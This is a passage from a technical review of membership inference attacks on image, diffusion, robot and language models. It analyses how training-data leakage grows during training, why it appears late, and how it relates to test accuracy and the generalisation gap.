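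| 10 | 42.6% | 37.6% | 5.0 points | 2.127 | 2.371 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 64.0% | 48.1% | 15.9 points | 1.232 | 2.095 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 67.8% | 48.1% | 19.7 points | 1.076 | 2.162 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 71.4% | 48.7% | 22.7 points | 0.967 | 2.226 | 2.3 |
| 110 | 99.0% | 61.6% | 37.4 points | 0.054 | 1.699 | 32 |
| 150 | 99.96% | 61.5% | 38.5 points | 0.010 | 1.735 | 177 |
| 200 | 99.98% | 62.3% | 37.6 points | 0.005 | 1.683 | 312 |

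Test accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy grow together over the first 40 epochs. Test accuracy then stalls. It is 48.14% at both epoch 40 and epoch 50, but the gap is almost 4 points wider at epoch 50, which would raise the gap attack's balanced accuracy from 58% to 60%. By epoch 100, test accuracy has gained only another 0.6 points, and the gap attack would reach 61%. Two checkpoints of the same model can therefore have the same test accuracy but leak different amounts of membership information.

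Between epochs 100 and 110, test accuracy rises by 13 points, the gap between training and test accuracy widens by 15 points, and the gap attack's balanced accuracy reaches 69%. The cause is probably a scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Over the next 90 epochs, both accuracies hardly change, so the gap attack doesn't improve, but the training loss falls to a tenth of its value. If the other attacks continued to improve, the extra signal must have come from the model's growing confidence on its members, as it did at Rahmani and colleagues' last checkpoints.

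By the final epoch, the confidence attack reached a balanced accuracy of 81.9%, LiRA 74.2%, the gap attack 69% and Merlin 56.5%. Carlini and colleagues found the reverse order for LiRA and the confidence attack. LiRA probably did worse here because Ding Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models, far too few to estimate a separate distribution for each image. Their LiRA caught 2.5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with the 27.6% that Carlini and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-100. These curves are therefore a poor guide to how a strong LiRA attack develops during training.

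Ding Chen and colleagues also chose the attack thresholds using the true membership labels, to find the most each attack could achieve. When they set the thresholds from shadow models instead, LiRA's final balanced accuracy fell from 74.2% to 67.5%, and the confidence attack's fell from 81.9% to 80.3%. Choosing thresholds with the true labels can lift an attack above 50% even against a model that leaks nothing, so it distorts results most in the early epochs, when the real signal is small. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, and it too leaves unclear whether the shadow models stopped at the same epochs as the target.

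### Following individual records

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did match the training lengths in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*. They trained image classifiers for 400 epochs and ran LiRA at every tenth epoch, each time using 20 models trained for the same number of epochs. Each record had a 50% chance of being in any model's training set, so they could calculate a true-positive and a false-positive rate for each record and track both through training.

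A record counted as robust while its true-positive and false-positive rates were both below one third. It counted as highly vulnerable once its true-positive rate had reached two thirds with its false-positive rate still below one third. Records moved from robust to highly vulnerable at an uneven pace. At a tipping point on CIFAR-10, about 13% of the records that were still robust became highly vulnerable between one checkpoint and the next. The older attack of Shokri and colleagues gave lower scores but the same pattern over time. The shadow models were always at the same training stage as the target, so the increase can't be an artefact of comparing models at different stages.

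The pace also depended on the training method. The peak share on CIFAR-10 was 2.7% with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, and 0.9% with sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant that looks for solutions where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the loss. The 13% figure came from a longer run with a third optimiser, AdamW.

Most of the records that were vulnerable in the final model began leaking well before training ended. By epoch 150, Yuetian Chen and colleagues could identify more than 70% of them by looking for the records whose scores had moved most. Epoch 150 is more than a third of the way through a long run, though they describe it as early, and image classifiers often come close to their final accuracy sooner than that. They do not report test accuracy at each checkpoint, so their results show when the leakage occurred but not how much accuracy the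 model had gained by then. The rates for individual records are also coarse, because only about ten models were trained on each record and ten were not, so one changed guess moves a rate by 10 percentage points. Their measure of movement adds up changes in both directions, including those caused by noise.

### Two points of accuracy on handwritten digits

The idea that extra training can reduce privacy much more than it improves accuracy predates LiRA. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues trained 100 handwritten-digit classifiers on 10,000 images each. To test an image, they trained reference models without it and measured those models' losses on it. They called the image a member if the target model's loss was lower than about 99% of the reference losses. They tested only images that a selection procedure had identified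 as unusual.

In one comparison, a model trained for 1,000 epochs reached 96% test accuracy and one trained for 10,000 epochs reached 98%. The generalisation gap was about 1 point in both cases, so the gap attack would have been right only 50.5% of the time. The share of flagged images that were members rose from 72.27% to 93.36%, and the share of members caught rose from 6.14% to 73.88%. Some of that increase came from the attack flagging images more readily, as the published rates imply that the share of non-members wrongly flagged also rose, from about 2.4% to 5.3%. However, that share only roughly doubled, while the share of members caught grew twelvefold.

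The shorter training did not protect everyone. A stricter definition of "unusual" left four images, and every time the attack flagged one of them in the models trained for 1,000 epochs, it was right. However, its detection rate was only 2.5%, or five correct detections over four images and 50 models each.

Long and colleagues trained the two groups of models separately rather than observing a single run at two points. Their selection procedure gave 28 images for the shorter training and 16 for the longer, so some of the increase could reflect easier targets. "Epochs" is also probably the wrong word, because a thousand full passes should take a digit classifier well beyond 96% accuracy. If the figures count training steps of 50 images each, the models made 5 and 50 passes over the data, and the first group would be at an early stage of training.

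### Image generators and robot controllers

Leakage also grows during training in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports attacks at successive points in training on CIFAR-10. As the quality of the generated images improved, the share of training images that the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a membership test began to work long before the models' output contained reproductions of training images.

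Attack success can also be high almost from the start. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined OpenVLA, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, during fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations. The attack compares the movement the model outputs with the demonstrated one and treats a close match as a sign of membership. Its AUC was 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000, then levelled off at 0.92 to 0.93. The robot's success rate rose from 60% at 1,000 steps to about 70%.

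Here the two curves flatten at about the same time, and there is no long early phase in which the attack fails. This may be because, unlike in the CIFAR runs, the model was already competent when fine-tuning began and there were so few demonstrations that even 1,000 steps can mean seeing the same ones repeatedly. The AUC is also an average-case score, and the attack on the first checkpoint of Rahmani and colleagues would have looked more successful on such a score. Language models mostly show the same upward trend, but *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found kinds of text on which attack success levelled off or fell with more passes over the data.

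### When the curves part, and what stopping early costs

Test accuracy and attack success rise together while the model is improving on both members and unseen records. If test accuracy stalls but the model continues to fit its members, attack success keeps rising, as in the CIFAR-100 run between epochs 40 and 100. The generalisation gap also grows during this stage, but it stops growing once training accuracy nears 100%. After that, only the loss shows that the model is still fitting its members more closely.

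Whether attack success keeps rising in that last phase seems to depend on the score. LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR more than doubled after the gap had peaked, whereas average-case scores follow the gap more closely. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023), which tested small learned additions to pre-trained image models, found that attack performance and overfitting both levelled off after about 500 epochs. These results come from different models and attacks. Rahmani and colleagues published only the strict low-FPR score for their checkpoints, and Ding Chen and colleagues' curves show only balanced accuracy, so nobody has yet shown the two scores diverging within one of these runs.

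It is well established that attack success rises as training continues. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), which averaged over four runs, found this trend for an attacker who can see inside the model, most clearly in the later layers. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) had already concluded from the trend that early stopping, or ending training before the model has fully fitted its data, is a defence that requires building nothing new, and that any more elaborate defence should have to outperform it. In *Semi-Leak* (2022), a study of image models trained mostly on unlabelled pictures, attack success rose sharply only late in training, and early stopping balanced privacy and accuracy better than the three other defences tested.

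Stopping training earlier reduces attack success but also lowers test accuracy, as the six CIFAR checkpoints show. Going back from checkpoint 6 to checkpoint 5 lowers test accuracy by 1.1 points and the share of members caught by a fifth. Going back to checkpoint 4 lowers accuracy by 3.6 points and the share caught by more than half. To bring LiRA's strict score down to roughly chance, a developer would have to return to checkpoint 2, where test accuracy is 68.3% instead of 76.8%, and the gap attack would still be right 59% of the time.

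## Why are attacks weak early in training?

Early in training, a model mostly learns patterns that many records share, so leaving one record out would barely change it. The records that would make a noticeable difference are mostly unusual, and networks tend to fit those later. Attacks also look weaker when they are scored by true-positive rate (TPR) at a 0.1% false-positive rate (FPR), which hardly responds to small differences between members and non-members. LiRA can therefore do no better than chance on this metric at an early checkpoint where the gap attack already beats chance.

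### What one update does to a member's loss

A record's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the model's loss on that record fastest. At each training step, stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a batch of $b$ records and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ controls how far they move.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived how much one record's share of a step changes the loss on another. When the step is small, training on record $z$ lowers the loss on record $z'$ by about

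$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z').$$

The dot product is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. If $z'$ is the training record itself, the expression becomes $\frac{\eta}{b}\lVert\nabla\ell(z)\rVert^2$, which Garima and colleagues call self-influence. On handwritten digits, the approximation correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss from each step.

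Each record shares its batch with others, and gradients that point the same way add up. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that this is why networks generalise at all. Similar records have similar gradients, so the average gradient is strongest in directions that help many records at once. Those directions also help similar unseen records.

A simplified calculation shows how small one member's own contribution is. Suppose every record's gradient has a part $s$ that all records share and a part $u$ of its own, at right angles to all the others. Over an epoch of $n/b$ steps, the shared part lowers everyone's loss by $\eta|s|^2 n/b$, whether or not they are members. Each member's loss falls by a further $\eta|u|^2/b$, thanks to the one batch that included it. The extra reduction is therefore

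$$\frac{|u|^2}{n\,|s|^2}$$

of the common one. With 25,000 training records, and $|u|^2$ a hundred times as large as $|s|^2$, the extra is 0.4% of the common reduction. Later, the network has learned the common patterns and the shared part has shrunk. If $|s|^2$ is down to a ten-thousandth of its old value while $|u|^2$ is unchanged, the extra is 40 times the common reduction. Members' losses go on falling while non-members' losses have almost stopped.

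Early training lowers the loss on members and non-members alike, which explains why accuracy on unseen records improves first. LiRA accounts for this shared reduction if its shadow models have trained for as long as the target, because their loss falls in the same way. Its attacks still fail early on because membership changes a record's loss by much less than the loss varies between training runs, which start from different random parameters and use the records in a different order. Suppose membership lowers a record's loss by 0.01 per epoch, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. The shift is a fiftieth of a standard deviation after one epoch, which is too small for any attack to use, and a full standard deviation after fifty.

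### Does the gradient account hold up?

Several results support parts of this account. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of CIFAR-10's training images and ranked all the images by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. A wrong label conflicts with what the network learns from similar images, so the network can fit it only through that image's own gradient.

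*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that gradients align more closely among photographs that a network learns early than among those it learns late. Adding or removing any one of the early-learned photographs therefore affects the model less. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test by Zielinski and colleagues, who changed the training method to suppress gradient directions that few records share. The gap between training and test performance shrank greatly, even when many labels in the data were wrong.

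The formula also implies that a member's exposure should depend on the learning rate when the model trains on it. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers split the training data into ten parts and used them in a fixed order. With a constant learning rate, later parts were more vulnerable, which suggests that subsequent updates partly erase what the model learned from earlier records. With a learning rate that rose and then fell towards zero, vulnerability dropped sharply for the last parts, because the updates had become too small for the model to learn much from them. Changing the order of the parts changed which ones were vulnerable, so the data themselves were not the cause.

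Yuetian Chen and colleagues tracked individual records through training and found almost no correlation between the size of a record's gradient and its vulnerability. They conclude that leakage comes from the whole course of training, not from isolated updates. The weak correlation is compatible with the formula, though it looks like a contradiction, because the formula has to be added up over every visit to a record. The correlation also depends on when one measures the gradient. A mislabelled image has a large gradient before the network memorises its label and a small one afterwards, so a single measurement could suggest either high or low vulnerability.

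*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that training records produce a strong shared gradient only at the very beginning of training, when the network still misclassifies most of them. Once the network classifies the ordinary records correctly, a small set of difficult records strongly influences the average gradient.

### What stability bounds guarantee

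A more rigorous argument compares two training runs that differ in only one record. If the two models end up nearly the same, that record had little effect. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used this comparison to show that short training limits overfitting. They call a training procedure $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if swapping any one training record changes the expected loss on any record by at most $\epsilon$. They proved that the expected generalisation error, the difference between average training loss and expected loss on new data, is then at most $\epsilon$.

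The proof follows the distance between the two models' parameters as both runs use the same random sequence of records, one record per step:

1. Both runs start from the same parameters, so the distance is zero.
2. With probability $1 - 1/n$, the next record is one that the two datasets have in common. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the learning rate is small enough, such a step cannot push the models further apart.
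3. With probability $1/n$, the next record is the one that differs. The distance then grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$, where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $L$ is a limit on the size of any gradient.
4. Adding up the expected growth over $T$ steps, and converting distance into loss, gives

$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

With $L = 1$ and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch ($n$ steps) and 0.2 after ten. It reaches 1 after fifty epochs, when it no longer rules anything out for a loss between 0 and 1.

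Neural networks don't have convex losses, so even a step on a record that the two models share can increase the difference between them. Hardt and colleagues therefore required the learning rate to shrink at least as fast as $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Their bound then grows as $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$, where $\beta$ limits how quickly gradients can change. This is slower than linear growth in $T$, but the bound still increases with every step.

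The proof for networks relies on a "burn-in period", during which the two runs are identical because training has not yet reached the record that differs. If each epoch goes through the records once in random order, then a tenth of the way through the first epoch, 90% of the members have not yet affected the model. No attack can tell those members from non-members, so any attack's membership advantage is then at most 10 points and its balanced accuracy at most 55%.

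After the first epoch, the bounds are less informative about attacks. They are upper limits, so they guarantee that overfitting is small early on but not that it becomes large later. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, Hardt and colleagues proved a limit of $2L^2/(\gamma n)$, where $\gamma$ is that minimum rate. This limit does not depend on the number of steps, so longer training does not necessarily increase leakage in every kind of model.

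The bounds also concern expected loss, but an attacker can use other information. Yeom and colleagues proved that a small loss gap limits one simple attack. A better attack can still succeed, as in the example of the 100 people's averaged measurements. The bound for networks assumes that the learning rate falls from the first step, but developers often hold it constant for many epochs.

### Common patterns first, exceptions later

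The toy calculation treated all records alike, but in real data some records fit the common patterns much better than others, and networks learn those first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded which of 1,000 examples it got right. With real data, the network almost always got many of the examples right and almost always got many others wrong. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce, since noise has no common patterns to learn.

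When between 20% and 80% of the training set had random labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network reached high accuracy on the training data. It then fell as the network fit the random labels.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) summarises work by Liu and colleagues that explains the two phases in terms of gradients. At first, the correctly labelled records dominate the average gradient, so the network tends to give even the mislabelled records their true class. It memorises the wrong labels only in the second phase.

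This makes a mislabelled record hard for a membership attack to detect at first and very easy later. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the model predicts "cat" in the first phase and has a high loss on the given label, whether or not the photograph is in its training data. By the end, a model that trained on the photograph predicts "dog", while a model that did not still predicts "cat". The two models' losses are then far apart, and LiRA uses this difference to detect membership.

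Random labels exaggerate the delay because they are unrelated to the images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares them with the mistakes people made when labelling CIFAR images. Networks memorised the human mistakes more easily than the same number of artificial ones, probably because the images people mislabel are ambiguous. The two phases may therefore overlap more in ordinary datasets than in the experiments with random labels.

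How many records does a network have to memorise? Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this for each record as

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{record in training set}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{record left out}].$$

If models trained on a photograph classify it correctly 95% of the time, and models that weren't trained on it do so 20% of the time, the photograph's score is 0.75. This is also the gap attack's membership advantage on that photograph, because 95% is the attack's true-positive rate and 20% is its false-positive rate.

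Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. On ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs, about 32% of training records scored at least 0.3. These were a mixture of atypical photographs, outliers and mislabelled ones. On handwritten digits, which vary much less, the networks memorised far fewer records.

Removing the memorised ImageNet photographs lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random selection. Memorising an unusual photograph helps the model to recognise the few unseen ones that resemble it. This may be one reason test accuracy and leakage can still rise together late in training. However, the memorisation scores describe finished models, so they can't be used to tell when the memorising took place.

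### Why steady growth can look like a late jump

Suppose an attack's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for members and one for non-members, and that their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. For an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker has to put the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the non-members' mean. The share of members above that threshold is

$$\text{TPR at 0.1\% FPR} = 1 - \Phi(3.09 - d),$$

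where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable lies less than $x$ standard deviations above its mean. For the best balanced accuracy, the threshold belongs halfway between the two means, which gives $\Phi(d/2)$. The AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$.

| Distance $d$ | Balanced accuracy | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.53 | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.48% |
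| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 14% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 46% |

If $d$ grows steadily from 0 to 3 during training, the first third of the run adds 19 points to balanced accuracy and less than 2 points to the strict score. The last third adds 9 points to balanced accuracy and 33 to the strict score. A plot of only the strict score would show a long period of little change followed by a sudden rise, even though $d$ grew steadily throughout.

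*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) estimated a cautious lower limit on leakage after every epoch of a 100-epoch run, expressed as the distance between two such bell curves. For a large image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the limit began near zero, rose gradually and levelled off near 0.6. A distance of 0.6 would give a balanced accuracy of 62% but a TPR at 0.1% FPR of only 0.6%, so the strict score would have shown little of the rise. The estimates come from one run per model and use artificial images as non-members, with a correction for how these differ from real images. A check with real held-out images gave higher and more erratic values but the same broad pattern.

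Assuming the same distance for every record is too simple, though. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, LiRA had a balanced accuracy of 63.8%, which corresponds to a distance of 0.7. For that distance, the formula predicts a TPR of about 0.9% at 0.1% FPR, but the attack reached 8.4%. A gap like this would arise if some records were much more exposed than others. Suppose one record in ten has a distance of 3 and the rest 0.1, and the attacker sets a separate threshold for each record. The average balanced accuracy is then 56% and the average TPR 4.8%. If every record had the same distance, a balanced accuracy of 56% would correspond to a TPR of only 0.3%.

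The strict score mostly counts records for which training has changed the model's output a lot. It stays low until the network begins to memorise unusual training records, and even then most members contribute little.

### What individual records do during training

In the record-by-record experiment by Yuetian Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, about 13% of the robust records became highly vulnerable within ten epochs at the tipping point. Their true-positive rates rose from below one third to at least two thirds. With a fixed threshold and bell-shaped scores, that rise requires a shift of at least 0.86 standard deviations. A record that moved at that pace for the whole run would end up more than 30 standard deviations from where it began. The jump in these records is therefore not just a product of the scale, because their exposure grew much faster at some times than at others.

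Some of the movement must be noise, however, because each rate is estimated from only about ten models. If a record's real true-positive rate is 50%, an estimate from ten models will be 30% or lower about 17% of the time, and 70% or higher equally often. Consecutive checkpoints of the same models share much of this noise, which makes false jumps rarer, but the published curves count only moves into the vulnerable group, not moves out of it.

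The differences between datasets fit the idea that exceptions cause the leakage. Over the whole run, the average position of the records, measured by their true- and false-positive rates, moved about nine times as far on CIFAR-10 as on handwritten digits. The peak was also higher for the deepest of three networks, at 13.9%, than for the two shallower ones, at about 10%.

Yuetian Chen and colleagues also compared each record's vulnerability with several measures of its difficulty. In the smallest network, vulnerability correlated with the time the network took to learn the record (0.41) and with the record's estimated influence on the model's predictions (0.45). The strongest link was with epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could remove. In the deepest network, its correlation with how fast a record's vulnerability changed reached 0.916.

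Those highest correlations may be partly artificial. Harder records were more vulnerable among those on which the attack did better than chance, but less vulnerable among the rest, where correlations were as low as about −0.76. The researchers suggest that difficult records in the second group help the model to generalise. But the same pattern would appear if estimates were noisier for harder records. Those records would lie further from zero in both directions, so splitting the data at zero would create a positive correlation on one side and a negative one on the other. The correlations over all records avoid this problem and are still clearly positive.

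Sharpness-aware minimisation cut the peak to a third of its level under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and most records ended training close to the line where true- and false-positive rates are equal. The network's loss was also lower throughout training, so a method can fit the data well and still expose fewer individual records.

### Weak early, but determined early?

Yuetian Chen and colleagues conclude that a record's vulnerability is largely settled early in training, because by epoch 150 they could identify more than 70% of the records that were vulnerable at the end. Attacks can still be weak early on, because an attack on an early checkpoint can use only what the model leaks at that point. A forecast only has to identify which records the model will later memorise, and that depends largely on how unusual they are. An observer could therefore make a good forecast from the difficulty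 of the records before the model had leaked anything about them.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence that vulnerability is determined early than it appears. The forecast relied on changes in measured vulnerability, so the attack was already responding to those records. The researchers also don't report how many records they flagged, and flagging a random 70% of the dataset would catch about 70% of the vulnerable records. Finally, a correct forecast doesn't show that the outcome was fixed. Testing that would require changing the training at epoch 150, for instance by giving the flagged records less weight, and seeing whether they still ended up vulnerable.

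### Early checkpoints as a reference

If a model has learned the common patterns but not yet memorised individual records, an attacker can use it to estimate a non-member's score. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes an attack based on this idea for cases where training shadow models would take too much compute. Instead of shadow models, the attack uses the scores of "neighbours", which are similar images that were not in the training data, to estimate the score the tested image would get as a non-member.

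Distant neighbours are a poor guide to the image, but very close ones are misleading if the image is a member, because a model that has memorised the image also becomes more confident about near-copies of it. Rita and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the neighbours on an early checkpoint, before much memorising has happened, and the image itself on the finished model.

The method was tested on 500 images with deliberately wrong labels, each in the training data of half of the 64 models. With similar test images as neighbours, using an early checkpoint raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-100 from 74.9% to 99.0%, but a simple global threshold already reached 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, a harder test, the global threshold identified 23.4% of members, the new attack with computer-generated neighbours and an early checkpoint identified 85.0%, and LiRA with its shadow models identified 97.0%.

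One of their graphs plots the attack's TPR against the epoch of the checkpoint that scores the neighbours. The target is the finished model at every point on the curve. TPR peaks at an early epoch and then declines because later checkpoints make worse references, as one would expect if the model memorises more as training continues. The decline doesn't mean that leakage falls during training. The benefit of using an early checkpoint is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the checkpoint that gave the highest leakage, and networks memorise wrong labels late.

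### When one epoch is enough

Models that start from pre-trained parameters can leak much sooner. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-2-XL, an older language model, during fine-tuning on news articles. After one epoch, the attack had an AUC of 0.895 and identified 54.1% of members at a 1% FPR. After three epochs, it identified 90.2%. The robot controller in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* also began to leak early in fine-tuning.

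The gradient account suggests that one reason is pre-training, which has already taught these models the common patterns, so much of what they still have to learn from a small new dataset is specific to its records. The attack on GPT-2-XL also measures how much fine-tuning has raised the probability of each piece of text. In effect, it uses the model before fine-tuning as its reference, and that model has not memorised the new data.

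When Cebere and colleagues fine-tuned all of a pre-trained classifier's parameters on CIFAR-10, leakage appeared earlier than in the same network trained from scratch, although it levelled off slightly lower, at 0.45 to 0.50. When they trained only a final layer of about 20,000 parameters, measured leakage stayed below 0.09 for all 100 epochs. Starting from a pre-trained model thus makes leakage appear earlier only if the parameters being trained can fit individual records.

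### Two timescales in image generators

Diffusion models show the clearest separation between learning and memorising. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They tracked the quality of the generated faces and the share that were copies. A face counted as a copy if it was at least three times as close to one training photograph as to any other.

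With the network size fixed, the quality of the generated faces reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photographs. The model began to copy its training photographs much later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph. That is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs, three times as long as the model needs to generate good faces, and nearly 5 million steps for 16,384 photographs, about fifty times as long. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, by the same factor.

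Training and test loss were almost identical at first, then separated at a time that was also proportional to the number of photographs. Before then, an attack based on average loss could hardly have distinguished training photographs from test photographs. The losses separated some time before copies appeared, which fits the earlier finding that membership tests on diffusion models succeed before the models reproduce their training images.

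Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to memorisation grew in proportion to the size of the dataset even when they used every photograph in every step. All models had then seen each of their photographs equally often after a given number of steps, so more frequent exposure in smaller datasets can't explain the difference. The toy calculation gives the same result. When a step uses every photograph, the shared part of the gradient lowers the loss on all photographs by $\eta|s|^2$, regardless of $n$, while a member's own part lowers that member's loss by only a further $\eta|u|^2/n$. Doubling the dataset therefore halves this extra reduction.

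Bonnaire and colleagues give a different but compatible explanation, derived mathematically for a simpler model. The function that removes noise from the training images has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and a jagged part specific to the training set. Networks learn smooth functions first, and they take longer to learn the jagged part as the dataset grows. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, 2025) reports that memorisation time was also proportional to dataset size in other image generators and in diffusion models for text, and proposes stopping training after a time proportional to dataset size.

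*Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured membership-inference attacks, which neither group did. Every attack it covers was weaker at the earlier of two checkpoints, which had half as much training as the later one. The earlier checkpoint still leaked substantial membership information. On CIFAR-10, four of the attacks had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77 at that checkpoint, though they identified only 3 to 8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

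For image classifiers, the evidence for a safe window is weaker. Arpit and colleagues found that adding training data increased the time a classifier needed to fit random noise much more than the time it needed to fit real images, which also suggests a safe window. But the two stages probably overlap, since Ding Chen and colleagues found that attack success rose steadily during training.

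## Among finished models, do the more accurate ones leak more?

During a single training run, attack success and test accuracy usually rise together. But finished models differ in size, architecture and the measures their developers took against overfitting, and two studies of CIFAR classifiers seem to disagree about whether the more accurate ones leak more. Carlini and colleagues found that more accurate models were easier to attack. Rahmani and colleagues, in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, found that test accuracy predicted leakage poorly and that the generalisation gap predicted it better.

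Accounting for training accuracy resolves most of the conflict. Whether a more accurate model leaks more depends on how it gained its test accuracy. Fitting the training data more fully tends to increase leakage, while generalising better from the same data tends to reduce it.

### The overfitting account and its first exception

The idea that neural networks leak because they overfit goes back to Shokri and colleagues, who limited the claim to models of the same type because their results included an exception. They had Google's and Amazon's cloud services train models on the same shopping records. One Amazon model had 100% training accuracy and 50.4% test accuracy, and the Google model had 99.9% and 65.6%. The Google model had higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, yet it leaked more. In the median class, 94% of the records the attack flagged were members,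 compared with 84% for the Amazon model. The services didn't disclose what kind of models they had trained, so the cause remained unclear.

### Two studies of CIFAR models

Carlini and colleagues trained simple convolutional networks and Wide ResNets (a stronger family of image classifiers) on CIFAR-10, in several sizes and with different optimisers and ways of altering the training images. For each configuration, they plotted LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR against the generalisation gap. Models with larger gaps were generally more vulnerable, but some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in TPR. When they plotted the same models against test accuracy, TPR clearly tended to rise with accuracy.

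Rahmani and colleagues attacked over 1,000 ResNet-18 models trained on the same data, varying only the training method. Attack success again rose with the gap. It differed by up to a factor of 10 among models with the same gap, and by up to a factor of 100 among models with the same test accuracy. They concluded that the gap predicts vulnerability better than test accuracy does, which they presented as contradicting the earlier study. However, they gave no correlation coefficients, and the largest spread in a plot can depend on a few extreme models.

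The two studies agree more than this suggests. Both found that leakage rises with the gap. Rahmani and colleagues also found that, among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones tended to leak more, the direction Carlini and colleagues reported.

### How training accuracy changes the sign

The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. If every model in a collection has 100% training accuracy, a model with 90% test accuracy has a gap of 10 points and one with 80% has a gap of 20. Test accuracy then determines the gap, so if leakage rises with the gap, it must fall as test accuracy rises.

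If two models have the same gap between training and test accuracy, the one with higher test accuracy also has higher training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model that Carlini and colleagues trained to 92% test accuracy has a gap of 8 points, and the earliest checkpoint of Rahmani and colleagues, at 67%, has a gap of 8.5. LiRA identified 8.4% of the first model's members and 0.10% of the second's. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but they show that a model can have a gap of about 8 points whether it has fitted all its training data or has barely begun to.

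The same effect appears within the study by Rahmani and colleagues. Their second checkpoint has a gap of 17.7 points and a TPR of 0.16%, while one of their finished models has a gap of 17.5 points and a TPR of 4.61%. That is a 29-fold difference in TPR, well above the tenfold limit they report for their 1,000 models. The spread in TPR among models with the same gap therefore depends heavily on whether the collection includes models that have not fully fitted their data.

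Rahmani and colleagues list sixteen models individually, six of them checkpoints and ten trained with different image alterations. A least-squares fit to these sixteen gives approximately

$$\log_{10}\text{TPR} = c + 0.13\,\text{gap} + 0.05\,a_{\text{test}} = c + 0.13\,a_{\text{train}} - 0.08\,a_{\text{test}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and everything on the right is in percentage points. The two versions are the same equation, because the second simply writes out the gap as $a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}}$. At equal gap, each extra point of test accuracy raises the TPR by about an eighth. At equal training accuracy, each extra point lowers it by about a sixth. Sixteen models are too few to trust the exact coefficients, especially as six come from one training run, but the signs match the patterns in the larger study.

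The trend across a collection of models depends on how training accuracy changes with test accuracy. If training accuracy rises by $s$ points for each point of test accuracy, the fitted slope is $0.13s - 0.08$, so more accurate models leak more when $s$ is above about 0.6 and less when it is below. Over the six checkpoints, $s$ was about 2.6. If every model has 100% training accuracy, $s$ is zero.

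Even a single technique can produce both trends. Shokri and colleagues trained classifiers of shopping records with increasingly strong penalties on large parameters:

| Strength of penalty | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.001 | 72% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 53% |

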